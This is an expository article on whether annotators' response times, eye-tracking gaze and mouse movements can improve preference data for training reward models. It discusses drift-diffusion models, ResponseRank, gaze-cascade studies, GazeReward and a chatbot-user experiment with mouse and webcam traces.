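The likely benefit of decision times depends on how consistent annotators are. With a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1, people pick the better option 88% of the time and would give the same answer twice in about 79% of cases. A timed answer is then worth 1.8 choice-only answers. The large gains in the table require much more consistent choices. A developer could therefore show annotators some of the same pairs twice before building a timing model. If annotators often change their answers, decision times will add little even if the DDM describes them perfectly.

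## When does a slow answer not mean a weak preference?

Suppose two annotators each compare a pair of chatbot answers. One is cautious (b = 2) and strongly prefers the first answer (v = 2). The other is quick to commit (b = 1) and nearly indifferent (v = 0.25). Under the drift-diffusion model (DDM), the cautious annotator takes (2/2)·tanh(4) = 1.00 time units on average, and the quick one takes (1/0.25)·tanh(0.25) = 0.98. Their average times are nearly equal, although one preference is eight times as strong as the other.

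An observer with many answers from each person could tell the two annotators apart, because the cautious one would almost never pick the second answer, while the quick one would pick it 38% of the time. Even then, the ratio v/b would make the stronger preference look only four times as strong.

Things besides caution can slow an answer. The table starts from a strong preference (v = 2, b = 1) and adds one cause at a time. The last column gives the drift a developer would infer from the mean time alone if they assumed that b = 1 and that nothing else slowed the answer.

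| Cause of delay | Change to the DDM | Mean response time | Inferred drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| Reading | 0.5 units of non-decision time | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Caution | Boundary doubled to 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Slower intake of evidence | Drift halved to 1 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| A lean towards the other option | Total starts at −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Interruptions | A pause of 10 units in one answer out of 20 | 0.98 | 0.2 |

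### Reading, caution and individual speed

Echenique and colleagues can subtract a reading delay if it is constant, but reading time depends on the length of the text, the reader and how much they skim. If the delay varies, a developer has to estimate it together with the boundary and the drift, possibly from a single answer per person. Echenique and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

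Caution and reading speed both vary with age. Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed across the life-span*, fitted the DDM to data from almost 1.2 million people who had sorted words and pictures into categories. Average response times rose from about the age of 20, but drift did not fall noticeably until about 60. Until then, older people were slower because they were more cautious and had longer non-decision times. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they aged, and its task had correct answers. If the pattern also holds for preferences, a developer who pools response times across ages will tend to underestimate the strength of a 55-year-old's preferences relative to a 25-year-old's.

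People also differ in how efficiently they take in evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues write the drift as v = β(u_A − u_B), where u_A and u_B are the values of the options and β is the person's sensitivity to the difference. A doctor may quickly see which of two medical answers is safer, while a patient who cares just as much takes longer. We can estimate only the product of sensitivity and value difference from choices and response times, so more timing data can't show whether the doctor cares more or sees the difference more clearly.

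### A lean before the evidence

The basic DDM starts the running total at zero, but someone who expects to prefer A starts closer to A's boundary. Suppose b = 1, the drift is zero and the total starts at +0.5. This person picks A 75% of the time and takes 0.75 time units on average. Dividing the mean signed choice by the mean time gives 0.67, which wrongly indicates a clear preference for A, since zero drift means no preference. Choices of A take 0.58 units on average and choices of B take 1.25, so the response times also seem to show a preference for A.

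Such leans occur in real decisions. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* reports that when people decide how to share money, some generally favour the selfish option before they see the amounts, while others favour the generous one. A DDM with a starting lean predicted new choices better than one without. The lean also explained why time pressure exaggerates people's usual tendencies, since it leaves them less time to gather evidence for the other option.

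A lean can also develop during a task. *Decomposing categorical and item-specific preferences using sequential sampling models* (Desai and Krajbich, 2020) found that leans grew when one side was consistently better and shrank when the two sides were equally attractive. An annotation project that always shows the newer model's answer on the left could teach its annotators to favor the left side. Randomizing the positions prevents this, but annotators may still lean towards a writing style they recognize.

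### Fatigue and interruption

Fatigue doesn't correspond to a single parameter in the DDM. Tired annotators may take in less evidence per second, which lowers the drift and slows them down, or they may rush to finish, which lowers the boundary and speeds them up. They may also fall back on habit. In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, participants increasingly chose their most frequent option as the experiment went on.

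Practice can outweigh fatigue, making early answers slower than later ones. Response times fell over the session in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*, so the researchers subtracted each question block's average response time before comparing conditions. A developer can make the same correction if the dataset records the order of the answers.

Interruptions have nothing to do with the decision, so the DDM cannot account for them. One five-minute phone call adds three seconds to the mean response time of a hundred answers, as long as a whole decision took in many of the laboratory experiments. Discarding very slow answers solves this problem but also removes some real hesitation. Konovalov and Krajbich got their best estimates from the slowest tenth of decisions, which a strict cut-off would delete.

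### Two good options or two bad ones

People choose faster between attractive options than between unattractive ones, even when the difference in value is the same. The basic DDM doesn't predict this. In that model only the difference in value matters, so choosing between two excellent answers should take as long as choosing between two terrible ones that are equally far apart. *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025) reanalysed 40 datasets while controlling for the difference in value. When people chose by preference, such as between snacks, raising the combined value of the options by one standard deviation shortened response times by about 4.5%. There was almost no effect when people compared numbers.

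The combined value of the options and the difference between their values can have similarly small effects on response time. In the first study of *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, people learned from experience what each option paid, and the regression coefficients were −0.06 for combined value and −0.05 for the difference.

The obvious changes to the DDM don't fit these data well. If people were less careful when both options were good, their boundary would fall and they would make more mistakes, whereas if good options were easier to evaluate, the drift would rise and they would make fewer. Pirrone and colleagues found no consistent change in accuracy except in brightness judgements, where it fell. The DDM can produce faster choices with the same accuracy only if the non-decision time is shorter, or if a lower boundary and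 a higher drift exactly offset each other. A model in which the options compete and the boundary shrinks over time can produce faster choices with either higher or lower accuracy, but Pirrone and colleagues describe these simulations as preliminary.

A reward model that treats a fast choice as a sign of strong preference would therefore tend to exaggerate the differences between good answers and understate those between bad ones.

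### Inferring how people think from how fast they choose

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation, and in several studies psychologists concluded that a choice was intuitive because people made it quickly. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) objects to this inference because, even if intuition is fast, a fast choice may have been an easy one.

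Two hypothetical researchers test whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. One happens to select fine ales and cheap bourbons, so most participants strongly prefer the ale and choose it quickly. The other selects cheap ales and fine bourbons and finds the opposite. Each could claim to have discovered an intuitive preference, but their results reflect only the quality of the drinks they selected.

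The team found the same problem in choices about money. Twenty-five people repeatedly chose between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for preference strength, so it isn't evidence that selfishness is intuitive. These people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and those who chose it most often showed the largest gap in speed.

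An influential 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who contribute more to a shared pot decide faster, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues repeated the game with 175 people and deliberately reversed the effect by changing how much each contributed unit paid to every member of the group. When each unit paid 0.3, the faster half contributed 14% of their money and the slower half 38%. At 0.9, the faster half contributed 70% and the slower half 58%. At the original 0.5, the difference was not statistically significant. Rand later gave a similar explanation with Evans and Dillon. Their 2015 paper, *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, argues that conflict between the options drives response times, and reports that intermediate contributions take longer than extreme ones.

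This critique supports using response times as evidence of preference strength, because its explanation of the earlier findings depends on that link. It leaves open whether people have a general tendency to cooperate, which experiments with time pressure can address more directly. But it rules out treating speed by itself as a sign of gut feeling. An annotator's fast answers may reflect the clearest preferences, so a developer should not discard them as thoughtless.

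### Comparing speeds only within similar groups

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use response times without modelling all of these influences. The method compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator, and uses only their order. It assumes that, within a group, faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences. The two annotators at the start of this section would belong to separate groups, so the method would never compare their times. An interrupted answer would drop to the bottom of its group's ranking, but an hour-long interruption would distort the ranking no more than a one-minute interruption.

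The method sorts each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison of strength zero at the end. The reward model predicts the strength s of each real comparison as the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of rankings, then gives the probability of the observed order. It fills the places one at a time, and the chance that a comparison takes the next place is

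e^s / (sum of e^s over all comparisons not yet placed)

Suppose the reward model predicts strengths of 1.7 and 0.5 for two comparisons. If the annotator answered the first one faster, the observed ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42. If they answered the second one faster, the probability is only 0.17. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed rankings more probable. The imaginary comparison, ranked last with a strength of zero, also trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher, because scoring the rejected answer higher would give a negative strength. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

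Grouping by annotator does not remove influences on response time that vary from one answer to the next, such as text length, tiredness or the quality of both options. Developers can form narrower groups, but these contain fewer comparisons to rank. In the language-model data described below, grouping by annotator left 2% of comparisons alone in their group. Grouping by 32 categories of text length as well raised this to 42%.

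Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated data, training small neural networks on up to 50 comparisons each. They divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the response times in each group by a random factor, which often made one group several times slower than another. ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the standard Bradley-Terry method while using 61–83% of the data. The saving was smallest when a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times, where ResponseRank reached 77.7% accuracy with all the data, compared with 76.3% for the standard method.

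Accuracy fell to 69.9% when the method ranked all the DDM times together, without groups, and to 67.2% when the researchers shuffled the times at random. Both results are well below the accuracy of the standard method, which ignores response times, although Kaufmann and colleagues describe the version without groups as slightly better than the standard method.

### The test on language-model preferences

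The team then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of language-model answers, with four judgements per pair. They trained each reward model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair to imitate ordinary data collection. They repeated the training 30 times and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts and answers.

Response times contributed almost nothing to ResponseRank's results. It scored 47.2 with response times and 47.7 with random rankings, while the standard method scored 52.6. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, response times raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.4%, but random rankings raised it to 72.2%, and training the standard model for less time raised it to 74.2%.

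The method did work when the team ranked comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed. The score rose to 55.6, 3.0 points above the standard method. Ranking by agreement also matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but it takes four judgements per pair, so it might not save money. Annotators had also stated whether each preference was slight or clear, and ranking by these statements gave 53.2, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

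Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation form obscured the link between time and preference strength. The logged time covered the whole form, on which annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated the strength of their preference and gave reasons. Their explanation is plausible because these extra steps take time that has little to do with how hard the choice was. Someone with a clear preference might even spend longer explaining it. But the dataset doesn't record the time spent on the choice separately, so the team could not check.

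Reading time is another likely reason for slow answers. The team found a typical correlation of 0.47 between an annotator's response times and the length of the text. Faster answers went with slightly more agreement, but the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.05 across the dataset and −0.08 within annotators. The within-annotator correlation weakened to −0.05 when the team also grouped answers by length. Longer texts tended to produce slightly less agreement, so part of the small link between time and agreement came from length.

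Agreement is also an imperfect measure of how strongly one person feels. An annotator can feel strongly about a political answer that divides the others, so −0.08 may understate how well response times track individual preferences. But the use of agreement in this analysis cannot explain why training on response times worked no better than training on random rankings.

### What a fair test would need

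A fair test would start by asking annotators only to choose between two answers, and the clock would stop before they rated or explained anything. Researchers would randomize the positions of the answers and record their order, so they could check whether annotators favored one position and whether their choices or timing changed over the session.

It would also log reading time separately. Annotators could press a key when they finish reading, but by then many will have started to decide and some will have finished deciding. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how annotators read alongside their preferences, including the order in which they moved between the prompt and the two answers. Researchers could use these records to separate a first reading from later comparison.

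Finally, each person would judge some pairs more than once. The consistency of their answers gives a measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on time or on other people's opinions. Repeated judgements also make it possible to estimate each person's boundary.

Existing data suggest that people may be inconsistent when they compare AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones. If all the pairs had been equally difficult, 68% agreement would mean that people picked their preferred answer about 80% of the time. Under the drift-diffusion model (DDM), a timed answer would then be worth only about 1.35 untimed ones, even if response times were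 measured perfectly. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so a test should include enough clear preferences to give response times a chance to help.

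## What does gaze reveal about preference?

Response time measures only how long a decision took, while an eye tracker also records what the person looked at first, how often they went back to compare, and where they were looking when they answered. Researchers have begun to test whether gaze data can help train language models. People usually look longer at the option they go on to choose, but much of the extra looking happens in the last second before they answer, when they may already have decided.

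### How eye tracking works

A laboratory eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films it. Software locates the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, and uses their positions to calculate which way the eye is pointing. The person first looks at a series of known points so that the software can match eye positions to places on the screen. *From zero to lab*, a guide to setting up psychology laboratories, gives a typical error of 0.5–1° for modern systems. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, one degree is about a centimetre on the screen.

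Trackers built into virtual-reality headsets can be nearly as accurate. The HTC Vive Pro Eye has an error of 0.5–1.1° in the middle of the wearer's view, according to *Exploring eye-hand coordination in central field loss with virtual reality*.

Webcams rely on visible light, so their accuracy depends on the lighting in the room. *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* cites a test with an error of about 4°. *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments* reports smaller errors of 2.4–3.7° with newer software. Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023), in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, reported an error of 1.4°, about half a degree worse than a laboratory tracker recording the same people at the same time, though some of the team work for the company that makes the system. Older software can be far worse. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis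 (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, tested the 2016 version of a widely used program on 20 people and found average errors of 10–14° under different calibration settings, or 8–10 centimetres on a screen 29 centimetres wide.

With an error of two to four centimetres, webcam eye tracking can usually identify which of two large pictures someone is looking at. But lines of text are only about half a centimetre apart, so it can't reliably identify which sentence of a chatbot's answer someone is reading.

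The tracker outputs a list of screen positions, which software groups into fixations. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), for example, counted a fixation whenever the gaze stayed within one degree for at least a tenth of a second. Researchers then assign each fixation to a region, such as the left-hand image, and add up the looking time, the number of fixations, the returns to a region and the switches between options. Many trackers also measure pupil size, but pupils respond to brightness as well as to interest. In *Spatial Color Efficacy in Perceived Luxury and Preference to Stay*, a study of retail interiors, looking time correlated with people's choices, but pupil size had no significant correlation with them.

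### The attentional drift-diffusion model

The basic drift-diffusion model (DDM) takes no account of where a person looks. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, added gaze to it. In their attentional DDM, the option a person is looking at counts in full, while the other counts for only part of its value. If r_A and r_B are the values of the two options, the drift is

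d·(r_A − θ·r_B) while the person looks at A

d·(θ·r_A − r_B) while the person looks at B

The constant d sets how fast evidence builds up, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the option the person is not looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference and the model becomes the ordinary DDM.

To estimate θ, the researchers asked 39 students to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then choose one snack from each of 100 pairs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The best fit to the pooled data was θ = 0.3, so a snack lost 70% of its value whenever the student looked at the other one. Fits to individual students averaged 0.52 and varied widely.

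Suppose someone rates snack A at 5 and snack B at 4. With θ = 0.3, the drift is proportional to 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 while they look at A and to 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 while they look at B. If they look at each for half the time, the average is +0.65, which favours A. If they look at A less than 40% of the time, the average favours B, even though they like A more. If they switch often enough for the two drifts to average out, then with the fitted speed and noise they would choose A about 66% of the time after equal looking, 78% after spending 60% of the time on A, and 50% after spending 40% on A.

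The discount could also explain why people choose faster between two good options than between two bad ones. If someone rates both snacks at 8, each look moves the total at a rate of 5.6, compared with 1.4 if they rate both at 2, so the total reaches a boundary sooner.

When a person dislikes both options, the effect of looking reverses. If both have a value of −5, looking at A produces a drift of −5 + 1.5 = −3.5, which pushes the person towards B. If this holds for chatbot answers, a developer who always treats longer looking as a sign of liking will misread comparisons between two bad answers.

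### Does looking cause liking?

Gaze drifts towards an option shortly before a person chooses it. Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) called this the gaze cascade in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*. According to Caltech's *The length of the gaze affects human preferences, new study shows*, they asked five people to pick the more attractive of two faces, and the participants at first looked equally at both. Just before answering, they looked at the chosen face more than 70% of the time when one face was clearly more attractive, and up to 83% when the two were closely matched. The shift was weaker when people judged the shape of the faces. The team proposed a feedback loop in which looking at a face makes people like it more, and liking it makes them look at it more.

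To test whether looking influences the choice, the researchers alternated the two faces, showing one for 0.9 seconds at a time and the other for 0.3. After 12 repetitions, people chose the longer-shown face about 59% of the time. The effect disappeared when both faces appeared in the centre of the screen, where people could see them without moving their eyes.

Two of the three researchers who developed the attentional DDM used the same timings in experiments published in 2008. They measured how much more often people chose an item when it was shown longer than the other item than when it was shown more briefly. The difference was 7 percentage points among 60 people choosing snacks, which could have been chance, and 10 points among 98 people choosing art posters, which means they chose the longer-shown poster about 55% of the time. Among another 105 people, who chose between foods that included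 Spam and baby food, longer exposure raised the choice of foods they did not dislike by 11 points and lowered the choice of disliked foods by 7, as the model predicts.

Other experiments have found effects of similar size. Bhatnagar and Orquin pooled these experiments in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022). People chose the option shown for longer 54.1% of the time. When experimenters controlled which option people looked at last, people chose that option 53.2% of the time. Controlling the first look had no clear effect.

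These effects are much smaller than a 70% discount implies. If two snacks are both rated 5 and one is on view for three-quarters of the time, the fitted model predicts that people would choose that one in about 85% of cases. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) suggests that the discount is inflated because some of the gaze in the original data came after the decision. Eyes move faster than hands, so a person can decide and then glance at the chosen snack before pressing the key. *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value* (Pleskac, Yu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with an analogy. If people chose by reaching for an item, their hands would also move towards it just before the choice was recorded, but nobody would conclude that reaching had made them like it.

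Zylberberg and colleagues built a model in which looking does not influence the choice, and the eyes move to the chosen item after the decision. The model reproduced the gaze cascade and people's tendency to choose whatever they looked at last. The researchers also found that gaze kept shifting towards the chosen item after the key press, when it could no longer affect the answer.

Another of their tests used choices that contradicted people's earlier ratings. Under the attentional DDM, someone who picks the snack they rated lower has usually looked at it for a long time, so the chosen item's lead in looking time should be larger for these choices than for choices that matched the ratings. In data from six studies, the lead was about the same for both.

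But a model in which gaze only follows the decision doesn't fit all the data either. It underestimates how strongly total looking time predicts the choice, and it doesn't explain why a longer first look makes an option more likely to be chosen even when the person then looks at the other one. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze reflects both the process of deciding and a decision already made, but none of the combined models they tried fits all the data.

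Even where attention influences a choice, it may do so by changing what people see as well as what they value. Pleskac and colleagues flashed a red dot for a fifteenth of a second, on one side or in the centre, and then showed 61 people two fields of flickering dots. One group chose which field would pay them more, with each dot worth a fixed amount, and the other judged which field had more dots on average. Moving the flash from one side to the other shifted the first group's choices as much as a difference of 11 dots would have, and the second group's as much as 8. The researchers interpret the extra three dots as attention adding value. On that reading, most of the effect was already present when people were only judging quantity.

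Looking at something appealing seems to make people slightly more likely to choose it, but the large shift of gaze at the end of a decision mostly results from the choice.

### Choosing between AI-generated images

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested gaze on a task that closely resembles preference annotation. Thirty people each saw 60 text prompts, with two AI-generated images per prompt. They picked the better image with an arrow key, taking 11 seconds on average, and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A laboratory eye tracker with an average error of 0.76° recorded their gaze.

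The gaze cascade appeared again. People divided their gaze evenly between the images until about a second before the key press, and when they pressed the key, they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Adding all the other gaze measures did not improve accuracy, and the location of the first fixation did not predict the choice.

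Without the location of the last fixation, the remaining measures still predicted the choice with 68% accuracy. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, and returned to the chosen one slightly more often. Papadopoulos and colleagues take this as evidence that a preference shows in gaze throughout the decision. That is possible, but these totals appear to include the final second. If a person looks only at the two images, and the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% over one second, it gets about 0.3 seconds more than the other. This is more than the whole difference of 0.17 seconds, so the totals may mostly reflect the cascade a second time.

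The number of times people switched between the images predicted their confidence better than response time did. Of all the choices, 55% were not high-confidence, so always guessing "uncertain" would be right 55% of the time. Predictions based on response time were 58% accurate, and those based on switches were 66% accurate. The gap is smaller when the task is to tell a confident choice from an uncertain one in a pair, where switches give the right answer 70% of the time and response time 66%.

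People switched 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high, so longer decisions only partly explain the extra switching. Over an 11-second decision, the difference is less than one switch, which is too small to infer much about any single answer. The cascade did not differ significantly with confidence.

### What gaze adds to training data

A 76% accurate guess about which key an annotator pressed is of no use when the annotator has already pressed it. Papadopoulos and colleagues think it is too early to train reward models on gaze without recorded choices. They see more promise in using switches to give confident choices extra weight or to send doubtful ones for a second opinion.

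Asking people how confident they are is much easier than inferring it from their gaze. The study's participants reported their confidence with one extra key press, which requires no eye tracker. The study also used those reports as the correct answer, so it could not show whether gaze reveals doubts that people fail to report. A better test would check whether gaze switching predicts which choices annotators reverse when they see the same pair again.

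Gaze could be more valuable where people make no explicit choice, for example when they browse a page of images. But the gaze cascade, the most informative part of the signal, is then hardest to find, because researchers locate it by counting back from the key press. That leaves mostly total looking time, which depends on the task. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* cites an experiment in which people asked to pick the item they did not want looked more at that item. Someone checking two chatbot answers for errors might also spend longer on the faulty one.

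The layout of the screen also affects what a tracker records. The students choosing snacks looked at the left-hand one first 74% of the time, and those who did so most often tended to choose it more. In *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* (2023), Eum, Dolbier and Rangel report that attention influences choice about half as much when people can see the other option out of the corner of their eye. Gaze data from different interfaces may therefore not be comparable.

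Placing images at random cancels out the effect of position on gaze, but not the effect of bright colours or a striking face, which are part of the image. A reward model trained on gaze would score such an image higher for attracting attention. If the extra attention also makes people slightly more likely to choose the image, their explicit choices will seem to confirm the score.

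## Do gaze and mouse traces help train language models?

Researchers have tried two ways of adding gaze to the training of language models. Some use software that predicts, from the text alone, how long a typical reader would look at each word. This needs no eye tracker, but it cannot show what any particular person liked. Others record what people do while they read a chatbot's answers, which can show individual preferences. In an experiment with paid chatbot users, mouse movements were more useful than gaze.

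### Gaze predicted from the text

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, a reward model that receives reading times along with the text. The reading times come from one of two existing models, both trained on recordings of people reading English. For each token (a word or part of a word), one model predicts the total reading time, and the other predicts five measures, including the length of the first fixation and the number of fixations.

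A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. GazeReward uses a small neural network to turn the predicted reading measures into lists of the same length. One version adds these lists to the text's embeddings, token by token, and another places them in front of the text as a separate sequence. Training then works as usual.

The team tested GazeReward on two collections of rated chatbot answers. Using Llama 3 8B, the best version raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1 and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2. The paper's headline figure of "over 10%" is a relative gain. On HelpSteer2, for example, the increase of 9.1 percentage points is 17% of the original 53.3%. Each result is an average of three training runs, and the test sets contained only 416 and 364 pairs.

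Predicted gaze contains no information that is missing from the text, so it isn't obvious why it should help. If x is the text and g(x) is the predicted gaze, the reward r(x, g(x)) still depends only on x. Two annotators who disagree about an answer have the same predicted gaze. The predictions could still be a useful hint, since a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs may not learn which words slow readers down.

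Another possible explanation is that the models without gaze were poorly trained. On HelpSteer2 they scored 53–55%, barely better than guessing. On RewardBench, another benchmark, the model based on Mistral 7B scored 41.2% without gaze, which is worse than guessing, and 60.5% with it.

In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained one version of GazeReward six times. The six runs averaged 69.2% accuracy on OASST1, almost identical to the original 69.3%, but with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The original gain from gaze in this setup was only 3.8 points, so three runs are too few to measure it reliably.

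Lee and colleagues then made a change based on how people read. Readers take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, mostly to its right. The researchers therefore spread each token's reading time over its neighbours, giving a token at distance d a weight proportional to

e^(−d²/(2σ²))

where training sets σ separately for the left and right sides. Accuracy rose to 74.8%, and the results varied less from run to run.

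The resemblance to human reading may not have caused the improvement. Spreading the time equally to both sides gave 74.2%, and on HelpSteer2, training produced a wider spread to the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes training more stable by diluting errors in the predicted gaze. They compared only models with gaze, so their results don't show how much the gaze itself contributes.

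Replacing the gaze data with data from other examples would be a better test. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reports such a test on models that answer questions about images. When the researchers shuffled people's gaze traces between examples, the models' attention no longer matched where people looked, but accuracy hardly changed (55.8% compared with 55.9%). A similar test of GazeReward could also replace the predicted reading times with word lengths, which are much easier to obtain.

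Predicted gaze might also reduce the compute needed for training. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) used it in the reward model and, separately, to divide the reward for an answer among its tokens. Training converged faster, and the models performed as well as those trained without gaze, or slightly better.

### How people read better and worse answers

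Early experiments with eye-tracking data had narrower aims than training a chatbot. Kiegeland and colleagues (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, used the data with direct preference optimization (DPO) to control the sentiment of generated text. In *AlEYEgnment* (2025), adding recorded and synthetic gaze data to preference training made models better at judging whether sentences were grammatical.

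Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded people reading the kind of text that reward models score. In a laboratory, 24 people read pairs of answers from OASST1, one answer at a time, and chose the better answer in each pair. The answers averaged 58 words, and readers' eyes skipped about half of the words.

People spent longer per word on the rejected answers and looked at each word more often. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, picking the answer with the shorter reading time per word would be right in about 58% of pairs.

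The preferred answers were also longer, so this finding may not contradict the usual pattern of people looking longer at what they prefer. Someone who reads a 100-word answer at 0.25 seconds per word and a 60-word answer at 0.30 spends 25 seconds on the first and 18 on the second, even though the second gets more time per word. A developer could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same recording, depending on whether they divide reading time by length. Length might even explain the effect, if people skim the later parts of long answers.

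The analysis is also weak evidence about the readers' own preferences, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the "preferred" and "rejected" labels from the original dataset. They therefore measured how people read answers that others had rated higher or lower. When they repeated the analysis with one of the gaze predictors from GazeReward, the difference in reading time was smaller, and the difference in the number of fixations was no longer statistically significant. When they included only answers on which all the readers had agreed, the differences in real gaze were still significant, but none of those in predicted gaze was.

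### Recording chatbot users

Chang and colleagues collected data on people's own computers instead of in a laboratory. Their dataset, IFLLM, comes from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers picked Wikipedia topics they wanted to learn about, asked a chatbot at least three questions on each, and had to spend at least 90 seconds doing so. In 695 comparisons, they saw answers from two language models side by side and chose one. About every tenth of a second, the website logged the mouse position and an estimate of the worker's gaze from their webcam.

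Chang and colleagues used these traces to calculate features such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, on these features and the lengths of the question and answers. For comparison, they trained a language model to predict the choices from the text alone.

The table shows how often each reward model predicted the worker's choice and how much language models improved when trained on its predictions. An AI judge measured the improvement on a ten-point scale.

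| Source of the preferences | Accuracy | Gain in judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze features | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse features | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze features | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

The paper's summary reports that accuracy rose from 55% to 64% and that the improvement in answers nearly tripled, but these results come from different reward models. The model with 64% accuracy uses both signals, while the one that raised the improvement in answers from 0.12 to 0.35 doesn't use gaze.

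### How reliable are the accuracy figures?

The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those on which they later tested the forest. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%. Removing weak features can legitimately improve a model, so the fair figure may lie between the two. The mouse-only and gaze-only results have the same problem. Even without this problem, the difference between 62.7% and 64.2% is only about ten comparisons.

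The traces seem to contain information that the text does not. Larger text models did no better than the small one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on these workers' choices, got 53% right. Chang and colleagues think the choices are hard to predict because all the answers came from good language models and the workers didn't know the topics well enough to notice subtle mistakes.

However, a model can predict a worker's choice without detecting a judgement of quality. The further a worker read into an answer, the more likely the forest was to predict that they preferred it. Chang and colleagues interpret this as people finishing the answers they like. But some workers barely read the answers. If someone reads only the left-hand answer and then selects it, their choice is easy to predict but is not evidence of which answer is better.

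Part of the signal may also come from the act of answering, just as people's gaze shifts to the picture they have chosen just before they press a key. Some features exclude the time when workers were probably filling in ratings or typing, but others cover the whole recording. The selection kept mainly the beginning and the end among features that track position in the text over time. A stricter test would stop the recording before the worker could start to answer.

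The workers also differed from ordinary users in that they were paid, and 27 of them did 80% of the work. Anyone who finished early had to wait out the rest of the 90 seconds, and had no particular reason to spend that time rereading the better answer. The 90-second minimum probably had little effect on careful workers, since it required an average of only 30 seconds on each of three questions.

### Training on the predictions

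To find out whether better predictions lead to better chatbots, Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models of roughly one to four billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate the answers in the dataset. The researchers then trained them with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs where the reward model is confident. GPT-4.1 mini, the AI judge, scored each model's answers to 300 questions before and after the DPO step.

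The mouse-based reward model gave the largest gain, and the average answer length fell from 229 to 203 units. The shorter answers count in its favour, because reward models and AI judges often rate long answers higher. Mouse-based training beat text-based training for six of the eight models, but text-based training did better for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B.

Adding gaze made the reward model slightly more accurate but reduced the gain from 0.35 to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest learned from noise in the webcam data. That is plausible given how inaccurate webcam tracking can be, but the evidence is weak. The reduction is only about twice its standard error, and the increase in accuracy was smaller still. The training method also relies on the reward model's confidence, so a slightly more accurate model could still do worse if it is confident about the pairs it gets wrong.

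More surprisingly, the workers' actual choices produced a gain of only 0.11. The mouse-based model mispredicts more than a third of those choices, yet training on its predictions produced three times the gain. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. A recorded choice doesn't show how sure the worker was, so they used ordinary DPO for the choices and the confidence-weighted version for everything else.

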